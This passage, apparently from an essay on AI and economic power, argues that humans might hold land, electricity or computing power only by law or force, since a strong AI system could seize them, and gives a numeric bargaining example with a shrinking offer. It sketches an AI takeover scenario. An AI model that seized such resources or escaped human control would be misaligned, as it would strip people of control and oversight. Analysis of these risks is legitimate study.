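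That prediction may be too pessimistic, because people could keep control of land, electricity or computing power without being the most efficient workers. But they would have to keep that control by law or force, and an AI system strong enough to take those things would not accept them as a reward. Suppose people can offer 700 today and that amount shrinks by 10% each period. They could win over the very patient member next period with 630, but not the period after with 567.
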